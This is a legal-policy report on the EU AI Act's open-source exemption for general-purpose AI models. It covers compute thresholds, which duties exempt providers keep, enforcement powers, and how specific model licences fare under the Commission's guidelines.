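# The open-source exemption for general-purpose AI models in the EU AI Act

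## How the EU AI Act treats general-purpose models and open releases

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns AI systems, meaning finished applications, and grades them by how risky their use is. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software for recruitment as high-risk, for example. Chapter V covers the general-purpose models on which many such applications run, and places duties on the companies and other bodies that release them. Under the open-source exemption, developers that let anyone download their models for free are excused from part of Chapter V if they meet certain conditions.

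Open-source AI systems have a separate rule, which is easy to confuse with the one for general-purpose models. Article 2(12) excludes these systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, fall under the bans in Article 5, or fall under the transparency rules in Article 50 (which cover chatbots and deepfakes, among other things). The law firm Orrick, in *The EU AI Act* (2024), calls this open-source exception "surprisingly limited". Open-source general-purpose models have no such exclusion, and Articles 53(2) and 54(6) exempt them from only some of the Act's obligations.

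### Which models and which developers

*Article 3* of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of applications. Developers cannot easily check a model against this loose definition, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) added a rough numerical test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and a model's training compute is the total number used to train it.

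A common rule of thumb estimates a language model's training compute as six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training data. By this rule, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, and one with seven billion reaches it after about 2.4 trillion. The test therefore covers many models small enough to run on a good laptop.

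The Commission chose training compute mainly because providers can estimate it easily, and acknowledges that it is an imperfect proxy for generality. The compute threshold can wrongly include or exclude a model. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, and a model under the threshold is general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks well.

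The duties apply to the provider, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark, for payment or free. They apply regardless of where the provider is based. If a developer uploads a model to another company's online repository, the developer is the provider and the host is not. If a consortium builds the model, the coordinator is usually the provider, though the European Commission accepts that the consortium itself may be the provider in some cases.

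Giving a model away can count as placing it on the market under the AI Act. The Act defines placing on the market as making a model available in the EU for the first time, and making available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays for it. A company that posts a model for free download to win customers for its other services is acting commercially. The Commission lists a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing on the market, alongside paid access over the internet and inclusion in a phone app.

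Universities and volunteer groups are harder cases because Article 3 does not define commercial activity. The Commission refers readers to the Blue Guide, its general manual on EU product rules, and to case-by-case assessment. When it raised the compute threshold after a public consultation, it explained that several smaller models in its draft came from non-commercial groups, were for research only, and were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. This suggests that it may not have academic releases in mind. The Act also excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Some of the most open releases may therefore fall outside Chapter V altogether and not need an exemption.

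### Two tiers of duties

Every provider of a general-purpose AI model starts with the same set of duties. Under the text that the European Commission publishes as *Article 53*, the provider must:

- write technical documentation covering the model's training, testing and evaluation results, keep it up to date, and give it to the authorities on request
- supply documentation to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems
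- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes detecting and respecting rights holders' opt-outs from data mining
- publish a summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office

Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before releasing a model. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models.

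The second tier applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as risk that comes specifically from capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models and that can spread at scale, for instance through the many products built on one model. The Act presumes a model has such capabilities when its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the general-purpose threshold, and the Commission can also designate a model below that line. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. In addition to the first-tier duties, Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

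First-tier duties concern records, disclosure and copyright, while safety duties appear only in the second tier. Article 53 requires providers to document any testing they did, but it doesn't require them to test a model for dangerous abilities or make it safer. Since the exemption covers only first-tier duties, it doesn't remove any safety obligation from open models. Below the systemic-risk threshold, Chapter V imposes no safety obligations on either open or closed models. The criticism that the Act lets dangerous open models through therefore applies more to where that threshold sits than to the exemption.

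### Open weights, open licences and full openness

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called parameters. Most of these are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network influences another, and training adjusts them until the model performs well. Someone who has the weights and knows the architecture (how the parts of the network fit together) can run the model on their own hardware and train it further. The original developer cannot see this or stop it by technical means.

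People often use "open source" for any model whose weights they can download. That runs together at least three things.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence permits. For example, the weights of Meta's Llama 3 (2024) are public, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission from Meta.

An open-source licence grants legal permission. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a very permissive licence long used for ordinary software. Users may do almost anything they like with R1. But DeepSeek did not give them the training data, so they cannot rebuild the model or check what went into it.

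Full openness means publishing the training data and code too. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, does this with its OLMo models, but few commercial developers do.

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, tried to settle what "open source" means for AI in October 2024. Its *Open Source AI Definition* requires developers to release the parameters, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require them to release the data itself, so even this definition is somewhat less than fully open.

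The AI Act requires less disclosure than the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Article 3, as adopted in 2024, defines 68 terms but not "open source". The working meaning comes from the exemption itself, which requires a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and publication of the weights and information on architecture and usage. Providers do not have to release training code to qualify, and the only information they must publish about training data is the summary required of every general-purpose model provider. A release like DeepSeek-R1's can therefore meet the licence and publication conditions and still fail the Open Source Initiative's definition. Llama 3's weights are public, but its licence includes terms that depend on the number of users, which the European Commission treats as disqualifying.

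### The exemption and its stated purposes

A provider does not have to prepare the two sets of documentation or appoint an authorised representative if it releases its model under a free and open-source licence, does not charge for it, and publishes the weights with information on architecture and usage. This exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Most of this is in the binding articles, but the condition about charging comes from Recital 103. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no rights or duties themselves. The European Commission still applies the condition, and a provider who disagreed would have to persuade a court that the articles don't impose it.

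The European Commission finds two reasons for the exemption in recital 102. The first is that openly licensed models can contribute to research and innovation and bring "significant growth opportunities for the Union economy". The second is that a provider that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information has already achieved a high level of transparency, which justifies lifting the transparency duties in particular.

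These reasons support different exemptions. Lawmakers kept the copyright duties, although waiving them could also have encouraged open releases, since they may take a small developer as much effort as the documentation. Recital 104 explains that an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer respected copyright. So the transparency argument seems to have set the limits of the relief. It supports the documentation waiver reasonably well, provided that people can learn from published weights what they would have learned from the documentation. It supports the waiver of the authorised representative much less well, because publishing a model does not give the authorities a contact in the EU, so that waiver has to rest mainly on the economic argument.

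### Dates and enforcement

Chapter V has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which appears to have left the exemption unchanged, judging by the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

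The grace period for older models also covers updates to them, because the European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. On this reading, a developer that released a model in June 2025 and an improved version a year later would have until August 2027 to comply for both, provided the improved version did not come from a new main training run. The Commission also does not expect providers to retrain older models where that is impossible or disproportionate, but they must disclose and justify any resulting gaps.

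The AI Office now has four main powers over providers:

- It can request information.
- It can evaluate a model, and demand access in order to do so.
- It can require measures, from reducing a risk to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.
- It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher.

The fixed sum is the maximum fine for any company with a turnover below EUR 500 million, which will include many of the smaller firms that release open models. A provider can be fined just for refusing an information request, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* when the powers took effect. These powers still apply to an exempt provider for the duties that the exemption doesn't remove.

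The European Commission is unlikely to start with fines. Its document *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical discussions with providers as the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where discussions are not enough. Companies that use a model in their own products can lodge a complaint with the AI Office.

### The guidelines and the Code of Practice

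Much of the rest of this report relies on the European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind providers. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission alone enforces Chapter V, and it has committed to basing its enforcement on the guidelines. In practice, they are therefore close to being the rule for a provider deciding whether its licence qualifies, at least until a court disagrees or the Commission revises them, as it has reserved the right to do.

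The guidelines explain who owes which duties, and the Code of Practice sets out concrete measures for meeting them, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. For signatories, the Commission focuses on whether they follow the Code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine. A provider that does not sign must show by other means that it complies, for example by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. Providers gain a legal presumption of compliance by following harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards adopted at EU level, or common specifications, which the Commission may adopt itself if those standards are late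 or unsatisfactory. Signing the Code does not create this presumption.

The Code of Practice is of limited use to an exempt open-source provider, because only its copyright chapter is relevant. The transparency chapter covers documentation that the provider does not have to supply, and the safety chapter is for models with systemic risk.

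## Duties that open-source models escape and duties they keep

The exemption removes the two documentation duties and, for providers outside the EU, the duty to appoint an authorised representative. Providers must still have a copyright policy, publish a summary of training content and cooperate with the authorities.

This division has not changed since lawmakers adopted the Act in 2024. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amends dozens of the Act's provisions but none of Articles 51 to 55, which contain the exemption. The European Commission's page for its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) still carries the July 2025 version.

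### Documentation and the representative

Article 53(1)(a) requires technical documentation for regulators. The exemption covers writing this documentation as well as handing it over, so an exempt provider may lawfully have none.

Article 53(1)(b) requires developers to give companies that build on their models information that provides a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do and enables those companies to meet their own obligations under the Act. Developers of exempt open-source models don't owe them this information. A firm that builds recruitment software on an exempt model still has the same duties for its high-risk product as a firm that builds on a closed one, but it has to rely on whatever the developer published and on its own tests.

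The authorised representative does more than receive letters. Article 54, in the copy of the Act that the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit concerned with risks from AI) maintains online, gives the representative these tasks:

- check that the provider has written the technical documentation and met all its other obligations under Article 53
- keep a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model's release
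- give the AI Office the information it needs to judge compliance, and cooperate with any action it takes
- end the arrangement if it has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, and tell the AI Office why

A non-EU provider outside the exemption has a representative in the EU who checks its work, including its copyright policy and training summary, and who must report a break with the provider. An exempt provider must still have the policy and the summary, but no representative verifies them. Publishing the weights does not fill this gap.

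### Copyright and training data

Collecting training data involves copying, and EU copyright law normally requires permission to copy a work. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of text or other data. Rights holders can opt out of the exception by reserving their rights, for instance in a machine-readable notice on a website. The copyright policy required by Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act must cover how the provider finds and respects these reservations. Signatories to the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice, for example, commit to using web crawlers that follow robots.txt, a file in which a website lists the pages that crawlers should not visit.

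The provider does not have to publish this policy, but it must publish the summary of training content required by Article 53(1)(d). The most obvious readers of that summary are rights holders who want to know whether the provider is likely to have used their work.

Lawmakers kept both duties because published weights don't show what data a model was trained on. Recital 104 gives this reason, and paragraph 75 of the guidelines repeats it. The weights are billions of numbers, each adjusted many times during training, and nobody can list the training documents by inspecting them. Researchers can sometimes get a model to reproduce a memorised passage, which is good evidence that the passage was in the data, but a failure to reproduce one shows very little. Documentation about architecture and usage doesn't help either, since a developer can describe both fully without mentioning a single source.

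This reasoning fits some releases better than others. The recital says only that an open release does "not necessarily reveal substantial information" about the data. A developer that publishes its entire training set, as the Allen Institute for AI does with OLMo, has revealed more than any summary would. Article 53(2) has no exception for this, so if such a model falls under Chapter V, its developer still has to fill in the summary template. This is probably little extra work for a developer that has already catalogued its data. Publishing a dataset also doesn't show whether the developer respected opt-outs when collecting it, so the case for requiring a copyright policy applies even to fully open models.

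It is less clear what the copyright policy requires of a developer that trained its model outside the EU. Recital 106 of the Act says that every provider on the EU market should comply, wherever the training took place, but recitals cannot create duties by themselves. The issue is now before the Court of Justice in *Like Company v Google Ireland*, a Hungarian publisher's case about Google's Gemini chatbot. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, which does not bind the Court, Szpunar (2026) considers whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU. He also regards the questions about training as hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on this publisher's articles. If the Court agrees, it may decide the case without settling the issue.

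Signing the Code's copyright chapter is one way for an exempt provider to show that its policy is adequate. The Digital Omnibus has removed the Commission's power to give an approved code general validity across the EU, which makes it less likely that the copyright chapter will ever bind developers who haven't signed it.

### What the AI Office can ask of a provider with no file

Providers of open-source models must still cooperate with the Commission and national authorities as necessary under Article 53(3). The main power backing this duty is the Commission's power to request information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask for the documentation a provider drew up under Articles 53 and 55 and "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act.

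If the AI Office requests existing documentation from an exempt provider, it will get little beyond the copyright policy and training summary. Its power to request additional information is much broader, but is tied to assessing compliance. The Office therefore probably couldn't use it to demand a complete set of technical documentation, since that would reimpose a duty that Article 53(2) removes. But it could ask how much compute the provider used, which websites it crawled, how it handled opt-outs, and whether it charges anyone for the model. Each question bears on either a duty the provider still has or whether it is exempt at all. The Court of Justice has not ruled on the limits of this power.

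A request must state its purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider that relied on the exemption and kept no records may therefore have to reconstruct parts of the missing documentation at short notice, possibly after the engineers who trained the model have left.

If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access the Commission can demand, which includes the weights, the source code, the hosting infrastructure and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. These rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can download an open-weight model and run its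 own tests without asking, so a formal demand would mainly be useful for things the developer kept private, such as training code.

The same regulation allows the Commission to order urgent interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, up to keeping a model off the market. The Commission can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and prima facie evidence of an infringement. An exempt provider has fewer rules to infringe, so the infringement would have to be something like a missing copyright policy, a refusal to cooperate, or a wrongly claimed exemption.

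The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, infers from them that the AI Office expects providers to have checked their models against the criteria for general-purpose models and systemic risk, drafted the documentation and appointed a representative. Mätzler's firm acts as a representative for model providers, so it sees the requests first-hand but also has a commercial interest in the subject. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered copyright compliance as well as safety and cybersecurity. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not tell Euractiv which companies had received them, so it is unclear whether they included any exempt open-source developer, to which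 the copyright questions would apply in full.

Companies that build on a model can also prompt an inquiry. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. A complaint that an exempt provider supplied no documentation would fail, but a company could succeed by showing that the provider never qualified for the exemption, for example because its licence restricts commercial use. The provider would then have to supply the documentation.

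### Showing that a model is below the systemic-risk line

Since the exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, an exempt provider needs to be able to show that its model is below that threshold, though the Act doesn't require it to file proof. But the Act puts the record of training compute in the technical documentation, which exempt providers don't have to write.

The European Commission's guidelines describe two ways to estimate compute. The hardware-based approach starts from the chips: the provider multiplies their number by the training time, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieved. The architecture-based approach starts from the model's design and the amount of data. For a dense language model, which uses all its parameters for every token, it comes down to the rule of six operations per parameter per token. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on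 15 trillion tokens gives

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about a quarter of the 10^25 threshold. The developer would have to train it on roughly 56 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

Outsiders can verify only part of this calculation. Anyone can count the parameters in published weights, but the number of training tokens has to come from the developer's records. Under recital 111, the cumulative total also includes compute for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data, so an estimate for the main training run alone is a minimum.

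A short note with the token count, chip hours and compute calculation, kept with the training logs, would probably cover most of what the AI Office might ask. It is easy to write during training but may be impossible to write two years later. The note isn't conclusive, because the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk on other grounds even if its training compute is below the threshold.

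### Other rules for open-source and research AI

Four other provisions ease the rules for open-source or research AI, but their effects differ. The Digital Omnibus rewrote one of them, Article 25(4), and left the other three, Articles 2(6), 2(8) and 2(12), unchanged.

Article 2(12) excludes most open-source AI systems from the Act, but not the models inside them. If a developer publishes a model and an open-source chat application that runs it, the application is a system and is mostly exempt, although Article 50 still requires that users know they are talking to a machine. The model remains under Chapter V, so the developer still needs a copyright policy.

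Open-source systems also remain subject to the bans in Article 5. Since 2 December 2026, these have also covered systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban if its system is meant for this purpose, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. According to recital 12 of the omnibus, which corrective measures are reasonable depends partly on how the provider distributes the system, with open-source releases given as an example. This presumably allows some leniency for developers who cannot update copies that other people have already downloaded.

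Article 25(4) requires makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source tools, services, processes and components are exempt, but the exemption doesn't cover general-purpose AI models. The omnibus kept that exclusion, added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier might provide, and made breaches punishable by fines.

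Taken literally, this means that a developer who releases a general-purpose model under an open licence must have a written agreement with anyone who builds a high-risk system with it. That is hard to reconcile with open release, since the developer usually doesn't know who has downloaded the model. The agreement would also require the developer to provide some of the information that Article 53(2) excuses it from providing. Posting a file for download arguably doesn't amount to "supplying" a particular customer, but it would then be odd for lawmakers to exclude general-purpose models from an exception for things made "accessible to the public". The rule doesn't apply until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission has to write guidelines on Article 25 and could resolve the question there.

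The research exclusions depend on purpose and timing and do not require an open-source licence. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development until the developer places the model on the market. Article 2(6) covers models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and it can still apply after release.

An open licence makes it harder for a university to rely on Article 2(6), which excludes models whose only purpose is research. Apache 2.0, a widely used permissive software licence, lets anyone use a model commercially. A research-only licence would support the university's argument, but the Commission treats such a licence as disqualifying the model from the open-source exemption. A university that wants its model to be widely used may do better to argue that it isn't acting commercially, and so hasn't placed the model on the market.

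### One model, two developers

Suppose that a US company and a start-up in France each train a dense 30-billion-parameter language model on 15 trillion tokens. In January 2027 both upload the weights for free download under Apache 2.0, with the required information on architecture and usage. Both are commercial firms and neither charges for the model. The main training run took 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well above the rough test for a general-purpose model, and further training added little. The Commission has not designated either model as posing systemic risk. Both firms are exempt, and the exemption makes their duties identical:

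| Duty | Either firm, exempt | US company, if not exempt | French start-up, if not exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Authorised representative, Article 54 | No | Yes | No |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
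| Cooperation with the authorities, Article 53(3) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Before uploading its model, each firm has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content on the AI Office's template. After that, it has to reply if the AI Office writes to it. Neither firm has to keep a record of its training compute, but both would be wise to.

The US company gains slightly more from the exemption because it doesn't have to find and pay a representative. The Commission can fine either company for ignoring a request, but collecting a fine from the US company, which has no office or assets in the EU, is likely to be slow and may fail.

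The US company also has more to lose if it turns out not to qualify. If its licence required large companies to buy separate permission, the documentation duties and Article 54 would both apply, because the Commission treats such clauses as disqualifying. A non-EU provider must appoint its representative before placing the model on the market, so the company would have been in breach from the day it uploaded the weights.

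## What the licence must allow

The US company in the last example could lose its exemption because of a single licence clause. The Act hardly explains what it means for a licence to let people access, use, modify and distribute a model, but the European Commission does in paragraphs 76 to 84 of its guidelines. It treats these as four separate rights, and a licence must grant all four to qualify.

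### The four rights

Access means that anyone interested can obtain the model without payment or other restrictions. Developers may take reasonable safety measures, such as verifying who is downloading, as long as these don't unfairly discriminate, for instance by country of origin. A licence that excludes whole countries doesn't meet this condition. Tencent's Hunyuan licence, for example, excludes the EU, the UK and South Korea, according to the software firm IntuitionLabs.

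Allowing use means that the provider promises not to charge for use of the model or restrict that use through intellectual property rights. Under paragraph 80, the licence may impose only two kinds of condition: attribution terms, which require people to credit the developer, and share-alike terms, which require anyone who passes on the model, or a version of it, to do so under the same or comparable terms.

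Modification means that anyone can alter the model freely. Paragraph 81 lists no acceptable conditions at all.

Distribution means people can pass the model on, subject to limited conditions such as crediting the authors and keeping their copyright notice. Paragraph 82 adds that people who modify a model should be able to distribute their version under different terms, even closed-source ones. Share-alike terms are meant to prevent this, so the paragraph makes an exception for conditions that paragraph 80 accepts. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, takes licences with or without share-alike terms to qualify. Open-source software has long used both kinds. The MIT licence lets a company build a closed product from someone else's code, while the GNU General Public License requires a company that distributes a modified version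 to share its source code.

Paragraph 83 then gives examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

- limits to non-commercial or research-only use
- bans on distributing the model or its components
- restrictions that begin above a certain number of users, such as a duty to obtain an additional licence
- requirements to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses

A term can fail without appearing on this list. A cap on the user's revenue isn't listed, but it fails under paragraph 80 because it restricts use and has nothing to do with attribution or share-alike. Bans on using a model's output to improve other AI models fail for the same reason. IntuitionLabs reports that Meta had such a ban in its Llama 2 licence and later narrowed it, and that Tencent still has a similar one. These bans would also be hard to defend on safety grounds, because they protect the developer from competitors.

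Whether a restriction disqualifies a licence does not depend on how many people it affects. Meta's threshold of 700 million monthly users affects only a handful of very large companies, while a revenue cap of $20 million a month affects thousands, and both disqualify the licence. This makes the test easy to apply, but it also excludes licences that are open to almost everyone.

### Bans on dangerous uses

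Many developers use the licence to forbid dangerous uses of their models. Paragraph 84 lets them include "specific, safety-oriented terms" for applications or domains where use would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. Without this provision, a literal reading of paragraph 80 would disqualify a model from the exemption even for a ban on designing biological weapons, because such a ban is neither an attribution nor a share-alike term. The safety terms must be proportionate to the risk and based on objective criteria that don't unfairly target particular groups of users. The licence must still generally permit use for any purpose.

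The Commission doesn't explain how the two paragraphs fit together. It probably intends paragraph 84 as an exception to paragraph 80, since the passage on safety terms would otherwise have no effect. Lawyers also normally read a specific rule as qualifying a general one, and the word "generally" in paragraph 84 suggests a default with exceptions.

There is a decent argument, though, that the licence can't restrict what a model is used for. "Free and open-source licence" was an established term in software long before lawmakers put it in Article 53(2), and there it excludes such restrictions. The Open Source Initiative's original definition, from the late 1990s, rules out licences that discriminate against any field of endeavour. A court might decide that lawmakers adopted this meaning and that the Commission can't loosen it through non-binding guidelines. So a developer whose licence has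 a narrow ban on weapons work is fairly safe from the Commission, but can't be sure that a court would agree.

Paragraph 84 covers restrictions on using a model in certain applications or domains, but it doesn't mention restrictions on modifying the model. Amazon released Ergo, a coding model with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December 2026. Its licence, for example, forbids users from deliberately circumventing the model's safety measures, according to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026). KBY Technologies' *Amazon Ergo Open-Weight Model* reports that Amazon allows some changes to safety behaviour, for uses such as content moderation. But the ban still limits what people may do to the weights, and paragraph 81 allows no such limits.

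The guidelines seem to let a developer forbid people from using a model to make weapons, but not from training it to stop refusing to help with this. This is odd because removing refusals is one of the most obvious first steps in misusing an open-weight model. It is probably an oversight, and the Commission could fix it by adding a few words to paragraph 84.

Licence bans do little to prevent misuse. One day after Ergo's release, KIberblick found versions with the safeguards removed on Hugging Face, the main public model repository. KBY Technologies considers the clause more a statement of intent than a control, because Amazon can't see what people run on their own servers. A ban does give the developer grounds to sue, or to ask a host to take down an altered copy, which helps somewhat against companies with a reputation to protect but very little against anonymous users.

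### Responsible-AI licences

The conflict between paragraphs 80 and 84 matters most for responsible-AI licences, often called RAIL. These licences let anyone use, modify and redistribute a model, including commercially, but ban certain listed uses. Anyone who redistributes the model or a modified version must impose the same bans on the next user. BigScience, an international research collaboration, used one of these licences for its BLOOM language model in 2022, and the image generator Stable Diffusion was released under a similar one the same year.

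Under paragraph 80 alone, no licence of this type would qualify. Under paragraph 84, whether a licence qualifies depends on its individual bans, and those in the BLOOM licence vary a lot.

The ban on exploiting or harming minors should pass easily. It concerns a serious harm, and it leaves legitimate users alone.

The ban on giving medical advice and interpreting medical results is much harder to defend. It covers a hospital's carefully tested diagnostic tool as well as an unsafe chatbot. The AI Act permits medical AI subject to safeguards, so a complete ban looks disproportionate.

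The ban on uses in law enforcement, immigration and asylum is somewhere in between. Such uses can threaten fundamental rights, and the Act classes many of them as high-risk, but it also allows many of them under conditions. Someone could argue that the ban unfairly targets police forces and border agencies as users, when paragraph 84 is about dangerous applications.

Another problem with the Stable Diffusion licence is that it requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model. This might help safety in some cases, but the requirement applies to every use, however harmless, so paragraph 84 doesn't seem to cover it.

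A single overbroad clause could lose a developer the exemption, even if the others are carefully drafted, so a long list of bans is riskier than a short one. A developer that wants to ban some uses and keep the exemption should name only a few specific, dangerous applications and leave out those that merely seem undesirable.

### Real licences against the test

Apache 2.0 and MIT are the safe choices. MIT only requires people to keep the copyright and permission notice. Apache 2.0 also requires them to mark the files they changed, and it ends the patent licence of anyone who sues claiming that the licensed work infringes a patent. Neither restricts who may use a model or for what. Mistral AI's *Mistral Small 4* announcement gives the model's licence as Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek lists both V4.1 Flash and the October 2026 update under MIT.

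The table applies the Commission's reading to these two and to six licences that developers wrote or adapted themselves. "Arguable" means a reasonable lawyer could defend either answer.

| Licence | Clause | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Keep notices and mark changed files | Passes | Attribution |
| MIT | Keep the copyright and permission notice | Passes | Attribution |
| Llama 3 | Separate permission above 700 million monthly users | Fails | User threshold |
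| Llama 3 | "Built with" label, and derived models must take the Llama name | Arguable | Goes further than ordinary credit |
| Llama 3 | List of banned uses | Arguable | Depends on whether each ban is proportionate |
| Mistral's modified MIT (Devstral 2) | No rights for companies with revenue above $20 million a month | Fails | Restricts use by company size |
| Mistral Research License | Research use only | Fails | On the Commission's list |
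| Mistral Research License | No distribution by commercial entities | Fails | Restricts distribution |
| Moonshot's modified MIT (Kimi K2) | Large commercial users must display the model's name | Arguable, probably passes | Attribution, but with a size threshold |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 licence | Separate agreement for larger hosting businesses | Fails | Separate commercial licence |
| Amazon's Ergo licence | Separate agreement for larger companies that host Ergo | Fails | Separate commercial licence |
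| Amazon's Ergo licence | No deliberate circumvention of safeguards | Arguable | Restricts modification |
| Amazon's Ergo licence | List of banned uses | Arguable | Depends on whether each ban is proportionate |

A model doesn't qualify if even one clause of its licence fails the test. This rules out Llama 3, Devstral 2, Kimi K3 and Ergo, as well as any model under the Mistral Research License. The arguable clauses in the Llama and Ergo licences would matter only if Meta and Amazon dropped the size thresholds.

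The name of a licence can mislead. Mistral AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covers the coding model Devstral 2, begins like the ordinary MIT licence by letting people deal in the model "without restriction". But its second condition removes every right from anyone whose company or employer had consolidated worldwide revenue above $20 million in the preceding month. This also applies to modified versions, including those made by other firms. If a start-up fine-tunes Devstral 2 (trains it further for a particular purpose) and gives the result to a large bank, the bank has no right to run it unless Mistral agrees to a commercial licence.

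The research licence fails even more clearly because its central restriction is almost the same as the Commission's first example. Mistral AI limits use to research that has no direct or indirect connection to commercial activity. This excludes any use by employees in their daily work, even a test. Companies may not distribute the model, even free of charge.

The licences for Kimi K3 and Ergo look alike but differ in scope. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the K3 clause from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi. It applies to any company that sells access to hosted models ("Model as a Service") if the company and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million over 12 months. Such a company needs an agreement before using K3 for any commercial purpose. Read literally, the clause covers a cloud provider that hosts only other developers' models and wants K3 for its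 own programmers.

Amazon's licence for Ergo sets the same revenue threshold, also counted across the whole corporate group. Companies above it need an agreement only to sell hosted access to Ergo or a customised version, not for internal use. Ergo is therefore free for nearly everyone, but it fails the test, as K3 does, because the Commission disqualifies any licence that requires a separate commercial licence for a specific use.

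Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025) for Kimi K2, the predecessor of K3, adds one condition to the standard text. Any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display "Kimi K2" on its user interface. One could read this as a restriction based on the number of users, which is on the Commission's list. Such a label is also closer to advertising than to a line in a credits file.

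The case for K2 is stronger because Moonshot doesn't require anyone to ask permission or pay, and its requirement to name the model is a form of attribution. If paragraph 80 lets a developer demand credit from everyone, it would be strange to penalise one that demands it only from large companies. Software licensing also offers a precedent, since the Open Source Initiative approved the Common Public Attribution License, which lets developers require credit on a program's user interface.

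Some licences go further and control names. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, requires a "Built with MiniMax AI" notice from everyone who distributes its model or a product that uses it. If they use the model to train or improve another and release the result, that model's name must begin with "MiniMax". Meta has an equivalent rule for Llama, so a company that used both to make a model it released couldn't comply with both licences. The notice is arguably just attribution, but the naming rule controls how other people brand their own work, and it doesn't fit easily among the "limited conditions" that paragraph 82 accepts.

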